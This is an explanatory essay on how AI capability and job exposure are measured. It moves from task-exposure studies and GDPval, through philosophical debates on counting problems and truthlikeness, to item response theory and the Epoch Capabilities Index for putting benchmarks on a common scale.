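The study's best-known result, with $\delta$ set at one half, was that about 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed and about 19% had at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on $\delta$. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed when software-dependent tasks got no credit, and up to 49% had at least half exposed when those tasks got full credit.

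Mouchel and colleagues note that researchers were still using the 2023 ratings in 2026. They rated the tasks again with seven newer models, under a rule that assumes the AI is an agent that can browse the web and use office software. They also adjusted one version of the results to match how people use Claude. The adjusted version gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings when software-dependent tasks get half credit, and more when they get none. They argue that no data can settle how much credit is right, and the choice does seem to depend on whether one wants to describe work today or what might happen once companies build the software.

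### Counting what people use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET's tasks. Anthropic uses these matches to calculate "observed exposure", which counts a task if it is feasible under the 2023 ratings and people use Claude for it at work often enough. A task gets full weight if people hand it over completely and half if Claude only assists. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighting them by time. Computer and mathematical occupations score 33%, compared with 94% under the 2023 ratings. Computer programmers score highest of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero.

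Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task needs at least 100 observations to count, so this measure also depends on how finely O\*NET divides the work. A broad task with 240 observations would count, but if O\*NET split it into three tasks with 80 observations each, all three would count as zero, even though people's use of Claude hadn't changed. A zero also doesn't show that AI can't do a task, since people may use another company's product for it.

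A small share of tasks can account for a much larger share of use. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai. Those ten are about 0.05% of the tasks on O\*NET's list.

For the June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) also surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to usage data. It asked them what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own, and what share they expected it to be able to do in a year. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. The shares people reported for the present were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than the 2023 ratings. People with at least 15 years of experience gave figures about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did.

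About 30% of the respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees. Respondents also had to decide what counted as one task, so some may have thought about how many different things they do and others about their hours.

### Testing finished work

Ratings and usage data don't show whether the AI's work is any good. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, the researchers looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay, and ended up with 44 in all. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital.

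Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote tasks from their own work and matched them to O\*NET's statements to ensure broad coverage. There are 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. Each is a request for a particular piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and experts take an average of seven hours to complete one.

The published results cover a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Each model did every task three times, and three experts compared each result with a human professional's work without being told which was which. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. The headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the expert judged the model's work at least as good as the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in October 2025, at 47.6%, but stronger models have come out since.

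A model exactly as good as the professionals would score about 50% if graders never called a tie, and more if they did. Work that loses the comparison might still be usable. Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% therefore doesn't mean that it could do 47.6% of these jobs. Every occupation counts equally, however many people work in it.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested many more tasks with a fixed standard of quality. They first used GPT-4 to find the tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, which left 62.6% of O\*NET's list. Another model wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words. Workers experienced in each occupation gave about 61,000 ratings across 6,648 tasks.

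The workers judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. They rated 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's and 27% as better. The 60% is an average over all 41 models, including small and old ones. The best models improved from about 60% on tasks of an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

All of these rates exclude the 37.4% of tasks that GPT-4 screened out. If AI failed all of those and succeeded at the same 60% rate on the remaining untested tasks, its success rate on the whole list would be about 38%. Even that would be too high, because many of the tasks are only partly text and the examples test only the part a model can answer in writing. Among job families, installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, at 69.0%, and legal work the lowest, at 49.8%. AI clearly can't do 69% of a mechanic's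 job; the study includes only the mechanics' tasks that involve writing.

The title refers to two ways that AI might spread through work. In a "crashing wave", models go quickly from failing to succeeding at tasks of a certain length, while in a "rising tide" they improve on short and long tasks together. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, a much smaller drop than in METR's data on time horizons. They think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks are a different kind of work, mostly programming and research with definite answers. But their examples give all the necessary information in about 150 words, which may remove much of what makes a long job difficult.

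If progress continued at the same pace, the best models would succeed on 88–97% of such tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because they think progress may slow. The forecast applies only to tasks that passed the screening.

### Work that isn't on the list

A common objection to these percentages is that a job is more than its listed tasks. Someone has to decide what to do next and keep colleagues informed, and O\*NET seldom lists such work separately. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether occupations can be broken down entirely into tasks, and that their analysis would be largely invalid if they can't. Tests of finished work have the same gap. For example, GDPval's requests include the full context and leave out work that requires people to communicate with one another.

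Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues allow for breaks and unlisted work by dividing only seven hours of an eight-hour day among the listed tasks. The actuaries' 89% becomes 78% when measured against the full eight hours. The remaining hour is an assumption, and people who mostly coordinate others may spend far more time on unlisted work.

AI can also create work that no list yet includes. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced, so staff now build tools to monitor the agents. Hiring managers have begun to emphasize judgment and autonomy more. Anthropic is not a typical employer, but the example shows that the tasks in a job can change as AI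 takes over some of them.

Researchers reply that task shares were meant to show exposure to AI, not replacement by it. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them. Mertens and colleagues expect many jobs to be reorganised around the tasks that people still do better, and say that wages could rise or fall.

The reply is fair to the 2023 study, but it answers only part of the objection. If the list leaves out part of the job, the estimated share of the job that is exposed is also wrong. Some researchers do use exposure to predict job losses. Anthropic calls observed exposure a measure of "displacement risk".

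So far, that measure has been only weakly connected with employment. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the most exposed occupations. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in those occupations fell by about 14% compared with 2022, but this was barely statistically significant. Anthropic takes one possible explanation from the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. When all the tasks in a job depend on one another, employment may change only once AI affects all of them. In such a job, going from 90% of tasks affected to 100% could change employment more than going from zero to 90%.

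## Whether problems have a natural unit

Bloom decides what counts as one Erdős problem, and the people who count software flaws and job tasks make similar decisions. If problems came in natural units, as matter comes in atoms, a better rule could replace these judgments. Philosophers of science faced the question of whether problems have such units in the 1970s, when some of them tried to measure scientific progress by counting solved problems.

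### Laudan's count of solved problems

Karl Popper thought that science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth. Thomas Kuhn instead described progress as a growing capacity to solve problems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* explains. Larry Laudan developed a problem-solving theory of progress in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), a reply to critics, he argues that truth is a poor goal for science because nobody can tell whether a theory is true, or even closer to the truth than its rival, whereas scientists can tell which problems it solves.

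Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, sets out the scheme of Laudan's book. An empirical problem is a question about the world, such as why heavy bodies regularly fall towards the earth. A theory solves the problem if it entails at least an approximate statement of what puzzled people, even if the theory is false. Ptolemy's astronomy put the earth at the centre, but for Laudan it still solved the problem of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. If a theory can't solve an empirical problem that a rival has solved, the problem is an anomaly for that theory.

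A conceptual problem is a defect in the theory itself. The theory may contradict itself, be too vague, or conflict with another well-founded theory or with accepted views about metaphysics or scientific method.

Laudan judges a theory by the number and importance of the problems it solves, minus the number and importance of its anomalies and conceptual problems. If $w_i$ is the importance of problem $i$, one can write this as

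$$\text{effectiveness}=\sum_{\text{solved}} w_i-\sum_{\text{anomalies}} w_i-\sum_{\text{conceptual}} w_i .$$

Science progresses when the effectiveness of its accepted theories rises. The formula for effectiveness has no denominator, so it can be used without knowing how many problems exist. A problem that no theory has solved counts against none of them. But if one theory then solves it, the problem becomes an anomaly for the theories that haven't, and their scores fall even though they haven't changed.

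Laudan offers guidelines for the weights. A solved problem matters more if:

- another theory has already solved it;
- it was an anomaly for another theory;
- it concerns basic processes that explain other processes; or
- it is more general, so that any solution to it also solves a narrower problem.

An anomaly weighs more when the prediction is further from the experimental result, and when it has resisted solution for longer.

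### Splitting one problem into many

Suppose one theory explains the tides and the fall of heavy bodies, while a rival explains only how the planets move. If all problems have equal weight, the first theory leads by two to one when planetary motion counts as a single problem, but the rival leads by six to two when the motion of each of the six planets known in Newton's day counts separately.

Koertge's *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1981) raises an extreme form of this difficulty by asking whether every theory solves infinitely many problems. A theory of planetary motion, for example, gives the position of Mars at every moment. Laudan replies that he credits a theory only with explaining what people have already observed, which is finite. Popper had wanted to compare everything that two theories imply. Those lists are infinite, so Laudan thinks comparison is possible only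 when one theory implies everything the other does, which rarely if ever happens in real science.

Laudan's reply removes the infinity, but people can still divide a finite set of observations in different ways. Koertge also asks whether an almanac solves scientific problems about when the moon will be full. If it does, a year of correct dates could count as one solved problem or as twelve or thirteen. Laudan calls his theory a sketch of a model and concedes that it still needs "unambiguous criteria for individuating problems" and for weighting them. Individuating problems means deciding where one ends and another begins.

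A fixed total weight for the motion of the planets, like a group's weight in a group average, would cancel the effect of the split. But this requires a number for the whole problem, and Laudan's guidelines only rank problems by importance. We can know that the planets matter more than the tides, and the tides more than falling bodies, without knowing whether the planets outweigh the other two together. The guideline about generality also leaves open whether a theory that solves a general problem earns credit for each special case as well. If it does, the theory's score rises whenever someone lists more cases.

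Another way to limit the list is to count only what puzzles people. On Laudan's account, as Koertge describes it, a supposed fact poses a problem only if someone thinks it deserves an explanation. People can puzzle over only a few things at once, so the list stays short, but it changes with their interests. Chemists once believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Most of them didn't think the gain in weight during burning needed explaining, so it posed no problem for their theory. The chemists who replaced phlogiston with oxygen had little interest in the essence of metals, which the old theory had described, so they didn't see giving up that question as a loss. Koertge would prefer an account of what is objectively puzzling, given what people know at the time.

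The history of chemistry also provides an apparent counterexample to Laudan's scheme. According to *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993), chemists between 1840 and 1885 preferred Liebig's theory of acids, which had three major conceptual problems, to Lavoisier's, which had one. Lavoisier's theory couldn't explain why compounds of hydrogen with elements such as chlorine are acids. Laudan could answer that this problem outweighed Liebig's three, or that Liebig's theory solved more empirical problems. The first answer is weak unless the weights are set independently of the chemists' choice, because suitable weights could justify almost any preference.

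Moser objects that Laudan's scheme rewards makeshift repairs. A scientist can keep adding narrow hypotheses, and each raises the theory's score as long as it solves an extra problem without creating new ones, even though the theory becomes less simple. A finer division of problems would make this easier, since each repair could then earn its own credit. Moser also finds the definition of success circular, because Laudan defines rational choices as those that increase problem-solving but needs standards of rationality to decide what counts as an adequate solution.

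### Identifying a problem by its constraints

A more promising way to tell problems apart is by what a solution has to satisfy. In *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, Nickles (1978) asks how far a problem can be identified with the constraints on its solution. His example is blackbody radiation from 1859 to 1900, when physicists wanted a formula for how much energy a hot, perfectly absorbing body gives off at each wavelength. In a later paper, *Scientific Problems*, he rejects three empiricist accounts of problems and proposes one that includes the constraints in the problem itself.

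If a problem is defined by its constraints, two differently worded questions pose the same problem when exactly the same answers would satisfy both, and a question becomes a different problem when its constraints change. Wilhelm Wien's 1896 formula for blackbody radiation fitted the measurements at short wavelengths well, but by 1900 new measurements had shown that it failed at long ones. On this view, Wien came close to solving the problem of 1896, and Max Planck solved a different one in 1900. The alternative is that physicists had a single problem all along, which Wien never solved.

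People who agree on a list of constraints can still disagree about how many problems it contains. A formula that must fit both short and long wavelengths can count as the solution to one problem with two constraints or to two problems with one constraint each. We can use the test to decide whether two descriptions pose the same problem, but not how large a problem should be.

### One weather report, two sets of questions

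The philosopher David Miller showed that the difficulty goes beyond splitting and merging questions. Two sets with the same number of questions and the same information can rank two theories in opposite orders. Miller was criticizing Pavel Tichý's 1974 attempt to rescue Popper's idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Tichý proposed listing the basic facts about a situation and counting how many each theory gets right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains Miller's example.

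Suppose today is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A describes it as rainy and windy but not hot. Theory B describes it as none of these. A has two of the three facts right and B has none.

We could instead ask three other questions: whether it is hot, whether it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and whether it is hot if and only if it is windy. "Hot if and only if rainy" means the day is either both hot and rainy or neither. Today is hot, rainy and windy, so the true answer to all three questions is yes.

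| | Hot? | Rainy? | Windy? | Right | Hot? | Hot if and only if rainy? | Hot if and only if windy? | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | | yes | yes | yes | |
| Theory A | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 | no | no | no | 0 of 3 |
| Theory B | no | no | no | 0 of 3 | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |

In theory A, the day is rainy and windy but not hot, so heat matches neither rain nor wind. In theory B, all three are absent, so heat matches both. B now scores two and A scores zero, although neither theory has changed.

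The two sets carry the same information. Anyone who knows whether the day is hot, rainy and windy can answer the new questions, and anyone who has those answers can work out the weather. For example, if heat and rain match, a hot day must be rainy and a day that isn't hot must be dry. The eight possible kinds of weather give eight different patterns of answers under either set.

Which questions seem simple depends on which words are treated as basic. If a "Minnesotan" day is one that is hot if and only if it is rainy, someone who grew up with "hot" and "Minnesotan" as basic words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and rain would seem to them the compound idea. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, so it gives no reason to call the new questions artificial for combining two simpler ones.

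The scores reverse because errors can spread or cancel. Let $e_h$ be 1 if a theory is wrong about heat and 0 if it is right, and define $e_r$ in the same way for rain. The theory is wrong about whether heat and rain match only when it is wrong about exactly one of them, so its error on that question is

$$e_{hr}=e_h+e_r-2e_he_r .$$

Theory A is wrong only about heat, but that mistake also makes its answers to both matching questions wrong. Theory B is wrong about heat, rain and wind, but its mistakes cancel in both matching questions, so it gets those right. A third theory, which says the day is windy but neither hot nor rainy, gets one answer right under either set of questions.

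Changing the questions can change the ranking of any wrong theory. Of the eight possible complete descriptions of the weather, one is true and seven are false. Under any three yes-or-no questions that tell all eight apart, three of the false descriptions get two answers right, three get one right and one gets none right. Depending on which questions are chosen, any false description can get any of these scores.

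A count of correct answers measures success on the chosen questions, and switching to an equally informative set can reverse the ranking of two test-takers who both make mistakes. Only a perfect score is unaffected by the choice of set, because someone who answers everything correctly on one set would also do so on any equally informative set.

### Are some questions more natural?

Most people feel that "rainy" describes a real feature of the weather and "Minnesotan" doesn't. Some philosophers defend this view. David Armstrong, for example, held that only some words pick out genuine properties and that developed science has to discover which ones. If he is right, an evaluator should count answers about those properties and ignore answers about invented ones.

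The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection about how anyone could know which properties are genuine. Suppose we know only that today is rainy, and we compare theory A, which predicts rain, with a theory that differs only in predicting no rain. On the ordinary questions, A must do better, whatever the rest of the weather is like. On the new questions, A might do worse, and it does if the day is hot, rainy and windy. We can't judge which theory is closer to the truth until we know which questions to use.

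Evidence might help show which properties are more basic. If rain causes floods and "Minnesotan" days have no common effects, that is a reason to treat rain as the more basic property. When scientists are unsure, they could give each candidate set of properties a probability and average the results. Such evidence seems a good reason to reject a test full of Minnesotan questions, but it doesn't tell us how finely to divide the natural ones. Whether the day was windy, and whether it was windy in each of its 24 hours, are both ordinary questions about wind, but an evaluator who asks about each hour gives wind 24 times as much weight.

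Tichý instead answered David Miller by denying that the two sets of questions have the same content. Theory A is one change away from the truth in the ordinary vocabulary, but its translation into the new vocabulary is three changes away. Tichý's defenders argue that a possibility's distance from other possibilities is part of what makes it that possibility, so the translation must describe something else.

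Tichý's view avoids a contradiction, but its consequences are hard to accept. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as the basic quantities, or with mass and momentum, and they normally treat the two versions as the same theory. On Tichý's view they may be different theories. Two groups of weather researchers using different vocabularies could also gather corresponding evidence and reach corresponding conclusions, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. Saying that one group has the better vocabulary would again require some properties to be more natural than others.

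### Letting the purpose choose the questions

People usually count correct answers for a reason, and that reason can determine which questions to ask. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor event prepares for whatever weather a forecast predicts. She loses 1 unit if she lacks shade on a hot day, 5 if she lacks tents in the rain, and 2 if her equipment is loose in the wind. She then loses 1 unit by relying on theory A and 8 by relying on theory B.

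Translating the forecasts into the other vocabulary makes no difference. If theory A predicts that the day is not hot and that heat matches neither rain nor wind, she can work out that it also predicts rain and wind. She makes the same preparations and suffers the same loss. Once she has assigned a loss to each outcome, she doesn't need to count correct answers, so the reversal can't arise.

This seems the best answer to David Miller's argument when a score serves a particular decision, but it gives different users different rankings. Someone who sells sun hats cares only about heat, which A and B both get wrong. Someone who studies whether heat and rain occur together has good reason to ask whether they matched today, which B gets right. No single set of weights for errors suits a test for the general public, so its designers have to choose between these purposes or combine them.

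Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that this kind of dependence on language extends beyond weather reports to any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence. He starts from Nelson Goodman's "grue" problem, in which an invented color word makes the same observations seem to support a different prediction. He concludes that evidence alone doesn't contain enough information to favor some conclusions over others. A purpose is one possible source of the missing information, at least for comparing scores.

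### Trusting only comparisons that survive every division

A more cautious approach is to accept a ranking only if it holds under every reasonable way of dividing the questions. On the ordinary weather questions, theory A beats theory B under any positive weighting of the three questions, because A gets rain and wind right and B gets nothing right. Splitting rain into morning and afternoon rain doesn't change this, as long as each theory gives the same answer for both.

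Other comparisons depend on how the questions are divided. Suppose theory D predicts a day that is hot but neither rainy nor windy. A leads D by two correct answers to one if heat counts as one question, but D leads by three to two if heat is split into three questions, for the morning, afternoon and evening. The cautious rule would leave A and D unranked.

The rule depends on which sets of questions count as "reasonable". If every equivalent set is acceptable, including the Minnesotan one, the rule can't rank any two of the seven false descriptions, because for any pair, some set reverses their order. Popper's definition of closeness to the truth had a similar problem. He avoided choosing basic questions by considering everything that follows from a theory. One theory was closer to the truth than another if it had more true consequences without any additional false ones, or fewer false consequences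 without losing any true ones. He compared the sets of consequences by inclusion, so a theory couldn't make up for a lost truth by gaining two others.

In 1974 Tichý and David Miller independently proved that this definition never ranks one false theory above another. The weather example shows one half of the proof. A has the true consequence "it is rainy" but also the false consequence "it is rainy and not hot", and B has neither. In general, if a theory with a false consequence $f$ gains a truth $t$, it also gains the falsehood "$t$ and $f$".

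The other half concerns losing a falsehood. Suppose A and B share a false consequence $f$, and B has another false consequence $g$ that A lacks. The statement "if $f$, then $g$" is true in the logician's sense, because $f$ is false. It follows from B, because $g$ does. It can't follow from A, because A implies $f$ and would then imply $g$. So A lacks the falsehood $g$ but also lacks this truth, which B has.

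The cautious rule is therefore useful only after someone has ruled out some ways of dividing the problem. If everyone accepts questions about heat, rain and wind but disagrees about their weights, the rule can show that A leads B under any of the proposed weights, but not that those are the right questions.

### Weighting every environment by its simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing questions by including every possible one. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define a machine's intelligence as a kind of average of its performance across all environments that a computer program can describe. An environment could be a simple guessing game or a simulated world. In each one, the machine acts, receives observations and rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can.

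A sum over infinitely many environments needs weights, and Legg and Hutter base these on simplicity. Let $V_\mu^\pi$ be the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $K(\mu)$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The agent's intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi .$$

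Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits about one in a million.

This weighting handles some kinds of splitting well. Suppose an environment takes 10 bits to describe, and each of its eight variants takes three more bits to specify which variant is meant. The variants' combined weight is $8\times2^{-13}=2^{-10}$, the same as the original's, so a large family of variants like these can't dominate the score just because it has many members.

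However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, a simple computer that can run any program. Changing the machine can change the weights by at most a constant factor, because a translator lets a program for one machine run on another. But the factor can be large, about a million if the translator takes 20 bits.

Such a change can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent succeeds only in environment X and another only in environment Y. On one machine X takes 5 bits and Y takes 8, so the first agent leads 1/32 to 1/256. On a second machine the lengths are swapped, and the second agent leads by the same amount. The choice of machine plays the same role here as the choice between "rainy" and "Minnesotan". Legg and Hutter describe their measure as free of subjective criteria but acknowledge that agents' relative intelligence can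 change with the reference machine.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that a suitable machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment. For example, a designer could build a machine that runs a chosen environment when a program begins with 0 and requires every other program to begin with a 1 and nineteen 0s. The chosen environment would then have a weight of one half, and all the others together at most about one in a million.

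Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the reference machine's complexity, for instance by capping its number of states and symbols. This would exclude many contrived machines, but it assumes that states and symbols are the right measure of a machine's simplicity. They also report that the ranking of some very simple agents didn't depend much on which natural reference machine was used. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the definition into a practical test by sampling random programs for one simple machine. Minor modifications to the machine left the results much the same. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the modified machines were all similar to the original.

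Even with an agreed machine, the formula assumes that simpler environments should count for more. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. A single environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight below $10^{-30}$. An agent that did very well in complex environments but failed in the simplest ones would therefore score very low.

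## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence requires testing a model in every possible environment. No evaluator can do that, so a practical scale has to come from existing benchmarks. Most of these report the percentage of assorted tasks that a model solves, which can rank models but doesn't show how large the differences between them are.

Suppose model A solves only easy tasks, model B also solves medium ones, and model C solves everything. Two suites of 100 tasks could give these results:

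| Suite | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy, 60 medium, 20 hard | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 20 easy, 20 medium, 60 hard | 20% | 40% | 100% |

If the models were released in that order, progress would seem to slow after B on the first suite and speed up after B on the second. The difference comes entirely from how many tasks of each difficulty the designer included.

A jump in the score can also come from a single skill. A model that goes from 30% to 50% on a test of 300 problems has solved 60 more problems, but all 60 may depend on one technique it has just learned.

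In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) tentatively suggests that a pass rate might be enough if every task is equally valuable, or if the same tasks are hard for all agents. The second condition would make the order of the agents reliable, but it wouldn't make a 10-point gain equally large everywhere on the scale.

### Four tests for a common scale

A scale that measures models, and not the habits of test designers, should give the same answer after four kinds of change:

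- Splitting. Someone divides a task into parts, and the models do the same work as before.
- Clones. Someone adds tasks that duplicate existing ones.
- Difficulty. Someone adds many harder or easier tasks of the same kind.
- Other models. Someone adds or removes models from the comparison.

A plain percentage passes only the last of these, since a model's share of solved tasks doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Passing all four wouldn't be enough, because even the number of letters in a model's name would pass them. A useful scale also has to predict how well models do on tasks that weren't used to build it.

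### Item response theory

Educational testers can use item response theory to compare students who sat different exams, because it estimates difficulty and ability together. Its common two-parameter form is the testlet formula without the group effect. The probability that test-taker $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}} .$$

When the ability $\theta_i$ equals the difficulty $b_j$, the chance of a right answer is 50%. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply that chance rises with ability.

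Take two items with difficulties of −1 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1. A model with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance on the easy item and a 27% chance on the hard one. To work backwards from results to ability, an evaluator looks for the $\theta$ that makes the results most probable. If a model got only the easy item right, the probability of that result is

$$P_{\text{easy}}\,(1-P_{\text{hard}}),$$

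which is highest, at 53%, when $\theta=0$. If it got only the hard item right, the best estimate is also 0, although that result is much less likely (7%). When all discriminations are equal, the estimate depends only on how many of the items a model got right. The table shows how it changes when they differ, and when someone adds a copy of the hard item on which each model repeats its result:

| Result | Equal discriminations | Hard item has a discrimination of 2 | Equal discriminations, hard item copied |
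|---|---|---|---|
| Only the easy item right | 0 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| Only the hard item right | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

When models take different items, the method adjusts for differences in the items' difficulty. If both items were two units harder, a model that got only one of them right would have an estimated ability of 2 instead of 0.

It handles copied items badly. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes local independence, which means that once we know a model's ability, its result on one item doesn't help us predict its result on another. A copy breaks this assumption completely. In the last column, two models that had tied are 1.7 units apart, although the copy adds no information about either. Splitting a task into related parts causes the same problem unless the evaluator adds group effects, as testlet models do.

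### When a single ability isn't enough

The formula also assumes that a more able model is more likely to answer each item correctly. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked this by ranking six models by overall performance and having each answer every item 20 times. They flagged an item if weaker models beat stronger ones on it by more than chance would easily explain. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, they flagged 48–58% of the items, depending on which six models they used. On the mathematics benchmark MATH they flagged only 4–8%, close to the 5% that chance alone could produce. On GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, they flagged 4% with one family of models and 28% with a mixed group. A question that seems faulty for one set of models may therefore work well for another.

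Some of these reversals have little to do with the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 BIG-bench Hard questions. Their method places questions close together when the same models do unusually well on them. In a task about following directions, the 145 questions whose right answer was "No" formed one cluster and the 105 whose right answer was "Yes" formed another. Some models evidently did better on questions with one answer than on those with the other.

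Luo and colleagues then estimated how much this effect contributed to each model's score. Leaving out the estimated effect moved two models hundreds of places in opposite directions, though they differed by only 14 correct answers. With so many models in the ranking, a small change in score can mean a large change in rank, but the example shows how little we can learn about two models from their nearly equal accuracy.

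One remedy is to estimate several abilities. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) did this with 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. The method used no information about what each benchmark tested, and it produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. Scores on BBQ, a social bias test usually classed as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety.

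BenchMIRT predicted whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly with 79% accuracy, compared with 70% for predictions based on the model's average score. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking models on randomly withheld questions. BenchMIRT's dimensions also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Ten of the 16 were safety benchmarks, so it isn't surprising that safety emerged as a dimension.

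### Choosing questions to suit the model

Item response theory can also make a test shorter. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used it to choose questions one at a time. After each answer, their program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question with the most information at that level:

$$I=a^2P(1-P).$$

A question gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. An equally discriminating question that the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly gives only about a fifth as much.

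Hofmann and colleagues estimated the item parameters from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. They then tested versions of six other models saved during training. The table compares three methods, using 10 or 500 questions per benchmark. "Rank error" is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. "Fluctuation" is how much the score moved up and down during training, relative to its overall change. Lower is better for both.

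| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage right | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Chosen questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in prediction comes from estimating ability, and most of the gain in stability comes from choosing the questions. With 500 questions, the rank errors hardly differ, so the method is most useful when testing is expensive. It also avoids faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while a chosen set contained 0.01.

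These results support item response theory as a way to measure models within a benchmark, but not as a way to join benchmarks together. Hofmann and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately because a single ability scale for all six worked less well. The fitted scales also get out of date. Questions that none of the 102 models could answer all receive practically the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't distinguish two new models that are both better than those 102 until someone refits it.

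### Linking benchmarks through shared models

The Epoch Capabilities Index does join benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which applies a formula like that of item response theory to whole benchmarks. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

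where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on it rise with capability. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

The method can compare two models that have never taken the same benchmark if other models link them. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the first has a difficulty of 0:

1. Model X scores 73% on the first benchmark, so its capability is 1.
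2. X scores 27% on the second benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2.
3. Model Y took only the first benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is 0.
4. Model Z took only the second and also scored 50%, so its capability is 2.

Z therefore comes out two units ahead of Y. This assumes X is about equally good at both kinds of test. If X is unusually weak at whatever the second benchmark measures, the method overestimates that benchmark's difficulty and gives Z too much credit. Real data contain many such links, so one odd model matters less. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

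The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. In their 2025 paper, GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI continuously updates the index's data and publishes the index on a different numerical scale.

To help interpret the capability scores, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons. The scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and a score one unit higher corresponded to a horizon about 40 times as long. The best models' scores had risen by about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, the ten leading models of late 2025, which were within 0.2 units of one another, spanned about four months of progress.

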